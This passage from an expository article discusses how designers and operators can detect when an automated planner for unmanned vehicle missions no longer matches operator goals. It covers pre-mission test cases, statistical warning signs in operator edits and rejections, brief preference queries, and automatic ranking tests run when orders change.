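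Designers also need situations to test. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes using situations in which goals conflict, including ones reported after a system has gone into service. A team could similarly make a test case from every plan that an operator sent back on a previous mission. The planner would propose a new plan for each case, and the operator, no longer in a hurry, could judge whether it was better than the original.

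### Warning signs during a mission

A planner that passed its tests in the morning can be misaligned by noon if the orders change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, describes assessing alignment as an ongoing process. During a mission, the easiest evidence to gather is how operators already respond to the planner's proposals. Its goals may no longer fit if operators repeatedly change plans in the same direction, make more manual changes than before, or reject plans that score well.

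Each has other possible causes:

| Pattern | Wrong world model | Low trust | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps adding tracking tasks | Targets move faster than the planner predicts | Operator lost a target earlier and now double-checks all tracking | Operator fixes the most visible problem and has no time to look for others |
| Manual changes become more frequent | A fault has slowed one vehicle, and the planner lacks this information | One bad plan has led the operator to redo everything | Operator makes hasty changes, then has to correct them |
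| Operator rejects high-scoring plans | The planner's route crosses a storm missing from its data | Operator doubts anything the planner proposes | Keeping the old plan is quicker than comparing it with a new one |

In the most successful missions of the OPS-USERS experiments, operators added search tasks to make up for the planner's short-sighted search paths. An observer could mistake these added tasks for a sign that the planner gave searching too little weight. Software that responded by raising that weight would have taken vehicles away from tracking without making the search less short-sighted.

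Even a clear pattern takes time to appear. Suppose that an operator whose goals match the planner's is equally likely to add or remove tracking when changing a plan. Six changes would then all go in the same direction about 3% of the time. At one change every 45 seconds, six changes take four and a half minutes, and in Clare and colleagues' experiment the next order came after five minutes. If the software tested five goals this way, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 16%.

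Rejections take even longer to provide evidence of a mismatched goal. Suppose operators reject a quarter of the plans from a perfectly aligned planner, about the rate at which air traffic controllers rejected their own solutions when these were disguised. Operators would then reject six or more of ten plans by chance about 2% of the time. But at one plan every 45 seconds, ten plans take seven and a half minutes.

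Further checks could help separate the causes. If the operator supplies a missing fact, such as the location of a storm, and the planner then prefers the operator's plan, the problem was in its world model. Changes to the plan that begin just after a new order suggest a mismatched goal, especially if they move the plan towards what the order requires. Low trust should affect many kinds of proposal, including those unrelated to the order. If rejections rise and fall with the number of unanswered messages, overload is a likely cause. These inferences are reasonable but untested, and several causes can be present at once.

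The absence of these patterns is not evidence of alignment either, because an operator who is too trusting or too busy may approve every plan.

Contradictory choices are more informative than simple counts. If an operator chooses plan A over plan B at minute 3 and B over A at minute 11, no single coverage weight explains both choices. If an order arrived in between, the priorities have probably changed. If no order arrived, one choice may have been a mistake, or the plans may differ in something the planner does not score, such as how close they pass to a radar. Brown and colleagues point to work by Bobu and colleagues in which robots detect that their existing measures cannot explain a person's input and ask for information about what is missing.

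### What fits into seconds

Most of this questioning belongs before the mission. In an hour, a planning team can answer 29 questions about a rover-sized problem or rank a dozen plans, and in a morning it can work on the weights. An OPS-USERS operator has about 11 seconds for each plan, which is enough for one comparison at most, and only if the operator skips something else.

One comparison at the right moment can still be worth the time. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), 22 people answered questions about their preferences while a simulated car was driving. One question might be whether to slow down behind another car or overtake it, because the right choice depended on how aggressive a driver the person was. The software needed fewer questions on average than the two methods it was compared with, and its driving was closer to what people wanted. The same approach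 could limit questions in a mission to moments when the answer would change the plan.

This study comes closest to mission conditions, but its participants were not supervising a fleet or handling other urgent work. The results for the goal-query methods come only from simulated people, and the tests of weights have involved researchers and reinforcement-learning practitioners. None of the studies measured whether professional operators under time pressure would answer correctly, or what they would neglect while answering.

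A test run on the planner avoids much of this problem because it uses computer time instead of the operator's. Before the mission, a team could prepare a few pairs of plans for each order it expects and agree on which plan in each pair should rank higher. For example, the planner should rank plan A above plan B under "search first" and reverse that ranking under "track first". When the operator marks a new order as received, the software could run the matching test almost immediately and raise an alert if the planner still ranks the plans as the previous order required.

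If the software has a list of possible orders, designers could also attach new weights to each one, so that the planner switches to them automatically. The test would then check those weights and whether the switch took effect. An order nobody anticipated would have no prepared weights or test, and the operator would have to compare the plans unaided.
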